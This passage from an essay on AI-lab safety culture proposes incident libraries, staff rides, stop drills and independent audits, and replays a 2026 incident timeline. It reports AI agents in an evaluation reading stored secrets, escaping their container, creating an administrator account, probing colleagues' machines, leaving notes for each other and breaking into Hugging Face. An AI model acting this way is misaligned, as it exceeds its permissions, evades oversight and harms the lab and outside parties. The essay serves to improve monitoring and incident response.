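The one-page accounts would go into a library shared by several labs and run by an organization that none of them controls. Sharing them creates an obvious security problem. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure for safety research, to balance openness against the need to protect dangerous information and commercial secrets. The library could work similarly, giving security staff at member labs the technical details and everyone else a version that describes the behavior without explaining how to repeat it.

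OpenAI has taken a step toward this. On 16 September 2026, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a process for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which the company's models misbehave, along with six reports from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues.

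The framework is voluntary, covers one company and focuses on what models did. Staff at another lab may learn more from an account of why somebody dismissed an alert. Such accounts are embarrassing, and lawyers may not want them written down, so they are also the most likely to disappear as the library becomes routine. A lab can check whether anyone uses the library by looking for cases from it in the trigger lists for later runs.

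### Drills and staff rides

Armies first used the *staff ride* to train officers. Participants study a battle, then go to the battlefield and stop wherever someone had to make a decision. Fire agencies do the same with past fires. On Storm King Mountain, a group might stand where some of the smokejumpers retreated at about 1:00 p.m. during the South Canyon fire. The facilitator would tell them only what the jumpers knew then and ask what they would do next. Afterwards, the group discusses which of its own habits might lead to the same trouble.

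Walking through events in order helps against hindsight bias because people have to commit to a choice before they hear the result. They usually know how the fire ended, but on a steep slope with incomplete information, they may find it harder to dismiss the original decision as stupid.

In place of visiting a hillside, a lab could use the original alerts, messages and logs from an incident. Eight or ten people, including an executive and some of the engineers who take on-call shifts, could spend half a day going through them. Each person would play a role and write down a decision before the discussion. Anyone who was there at the time could come and describe it, but they shouldn't be required to.

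OpenAI's rebuilding of its package service in July would make a good stop on a staff ride. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July and had a rebuilt service online by 01:16 on 6 July. At 12:56 that day, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the service failed. OpenAI hasn't said whether anyone noticed, but a tired responder could easily have taken those failures as proof that the repair had worked. Participants could discuss whether they would have restarted the tests the next day. OpenAI did, and agents reached the internet at 00:06 on 8 July.

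A lab could hold drills in which staff practice stopping its systems. Four times a year, without warning, the duty officer would tell the on-call engineer to halt a real but unimportant run, then record how long it took and whether anything kept running. Once a year, the drill should include the step people most want to avoid, such as cutting off a model that customers are using, perhaps for a few minutes and for a small share of users.

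The half-day exercise would take about five working days of staff time in total. At $2 per chip per hour, stopping a 1,000-chip run for an hour would waste $2,000. Drills become less useful when people know the date in advance or the scenario never changes. A staff ride can turn into a lecture in which an executive explains the official version of events.

OpenAI has done something like a drill for its software. It put a model back into a small set of situations in which it had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behavior, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. But in one missed case, the model looked around other machines and tried to get into some that belonged to other employees, without a good reason. It failed, and the low rating may be fair. Still, the alert that on-call staff set aside on 27 June was also about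 agents probing a network, so the missed case would be a good one to discuss with the people who answer alerts.

### Replaying July

OpenAI's published timeline allows a rough estimate of what a 30-minute default would have changed on 19 July, the day its staff finally began stopping the runs. All times are UTC.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert |
| **12:33** | **The 30-minute limit would have run out** |
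| 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool |
| 15:59 | Agents break out of their container and take control of the machine it runs on |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account on the package service |
| 17:34 | An agent solves a hacking task in the way OpenAI had intended |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the runs |

The responders took five hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the runs. A stop at 12:33 would have come more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

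Staff may not have been able to stop the right run at 12:33, because the alert was about unusual activity on the package service and they connected it to ExploitGym only later. To be safe, the on-call engineer would have had to stop every job that used the service, which is a much bigger decision to make after half an hour. OpenAI's new central system should make this easier, since it keeps track of all research jobs.

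A stop that day would also have come too late to protect anyone but OpenAI, because the agents had finished breaking into Hugging Face by 13 July.

The alert on 27 June offered a much better chance. It was correct and responders traced it to the right evaluation, so the rule would have required a pause. OpenAI hasn't published the time of the alert. Agents had gained administrator access to the package service on the evening of 26 June, but they didn't use it to run their own code there until 29 June. They ran their first commands on Hugging Face's machines on 11 July, two weeks after the alert.

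A pause alone might not have changed much. The agents got out again within about a day of the July restart, and might have done the same after a restart on 28 June. For a pause to help, the duty officer would have had to ask why agents were writing notes to each other. She would have learned from a lookout's log or a close-call report from late May that it had happened before. Without that information, she could reasonably have treated it as a one-time security fault and approved the restart.

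Software agents can also do a lot in thirty minutes. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. At that average rate, agents would take almost 150 actions while a person spent thirty minutes deciding whether an alert was real.

### What the false alarms would cost

OpenAI hasn't published how often its alarms are false, so the figures here are assumptions. Suppose a typical evaluation uses 2,000 chips at $2 an hour each, and an alarm stops it for four hours and occupies three engineers who each cost $200 an hour. Each false alarm then costs $16,000 in idle chips and $2,400 in staff time. Suppose also that one real alarm occurs every three months.

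| False alarms for each real one | Cost per real alarm | False alarms per week |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $92,000 | 0.4 |
| 50 | $920,000 | 4 |
| 500 | $9.2 million | 38 |

A two-week pause of 100,000 chips would cost about $67 million. If stopping early prevented one such pause, even 500 false alarms would be worth the money.

False alarms would probably wear out a lab's on-call team before they used up its budget, so reducing them matters more for keeping people's attention than for saving money on chips. Before the South Canyon fire, red flag warnings came only about twice a week, yet they had lost their effect. An on-call team that got four false alarms a week might easily stop taking them seriously, and one that got 38 almost certainly would.

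The result is worse for a large training run. If the run used 100,000 chips, each four-hour stop would cost about $800,000, and a little over 80 false alarms would use up the $67 million. A lab would want more reliable alarms for such a run, or a way to stop only part of it. OpenAI is building tools that can halt work by type of agent or task, which would help.

Hindsight makes the replay look better than it should. It tests two alerts now known to be real, out of an unknown number, against a time limit that OpenAI chose after the incident. A trigger list written now would include agents leaving messages for one another, but hardly anyone would have thought of that in early May. The replay also assumes that staff would have obeyed the rule, but on 27 June a tired engineer could have argued that an alert about hacking in a hacking test was by definition a false alarm.

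### Telling a living practice from a written one

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, a month before its on-call staff let the test continue. The framework may not have applied to that test. Even so, an auditor who read only the company's documents in June would have learned little about how the staff would respond to the alert.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors check a company's safety claims using confidential information, including interviews with staff and records of how leaders make decisions. The auditors would examine the whole company as well as its models. Automated checks would monitor whatever changes quickly, and a new release or a serious incident would prompt a review. Safety culture changes more slowly, so auditors would examine it in depth from time to time.

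The paper describes four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the researchers want the leading companies to reach the second level soon, where auditors would rely less on what a company tells them. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't feasible yet. So for now, a lab might be able to fake a good safety culture for visitors without being caught.

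An auditor could still make staging difficult. These checks are suggestions based on the six designs and do not come from the paper:

- Ask the engineer on the night shift who can stop a run, then compare the answer with the written policy.
- Follow one real stop from the first alert to the restart, and ask what people learned in between.
- Look for false alarms. A lab that stops runs by default will sometimes stop them for nothing, so a year without any suggests that nobody uses the rule.
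- Find the last few people who refused a job, and ask them in private what happened next.
- Call an unannounced drill, and time it.

Each check looks for an inconvenience the practice should have caused, such as a late launch or an annoyed executive, because paperwork alone rarely causes one. But a company that knows the questions can prepare for them, so auditors should vary them. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own criteria and keep companies from gaming them.

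Interviews also depend on trust. After the three dismissals, OpenAI's staff may be careful about what they tell an outsider, even one the company invited. An auditor would need the company's written permission for staff to speak freely, and shouldn't tell managers who said what.

Auditors also need to be independent of the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry, and answer to a body that can revoke their accreditation. They worry that auditing could otherwise become a box-checking exercise. Several of them work for organizations that assess AI models, so they have some interest in more audits being done.

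An auditor of safety culture should be able to choose which dates to examine, because the company's control over the scope can matter as much as who pays. METR's investigation of the July incident covered 26 June to 13 July. That period ended six days before the alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the runs, so the investigation left out the five and a half hours in which an auditor could have learned most about how the staff respond.

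Audit results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those change. A finding about safety culture might lapse when a lab appoints a new head of safety or doubles its staff in a year. After that much growth, most of the people the auditors interviewed might still be there, but many of the engineers answering alerts at night would be new.
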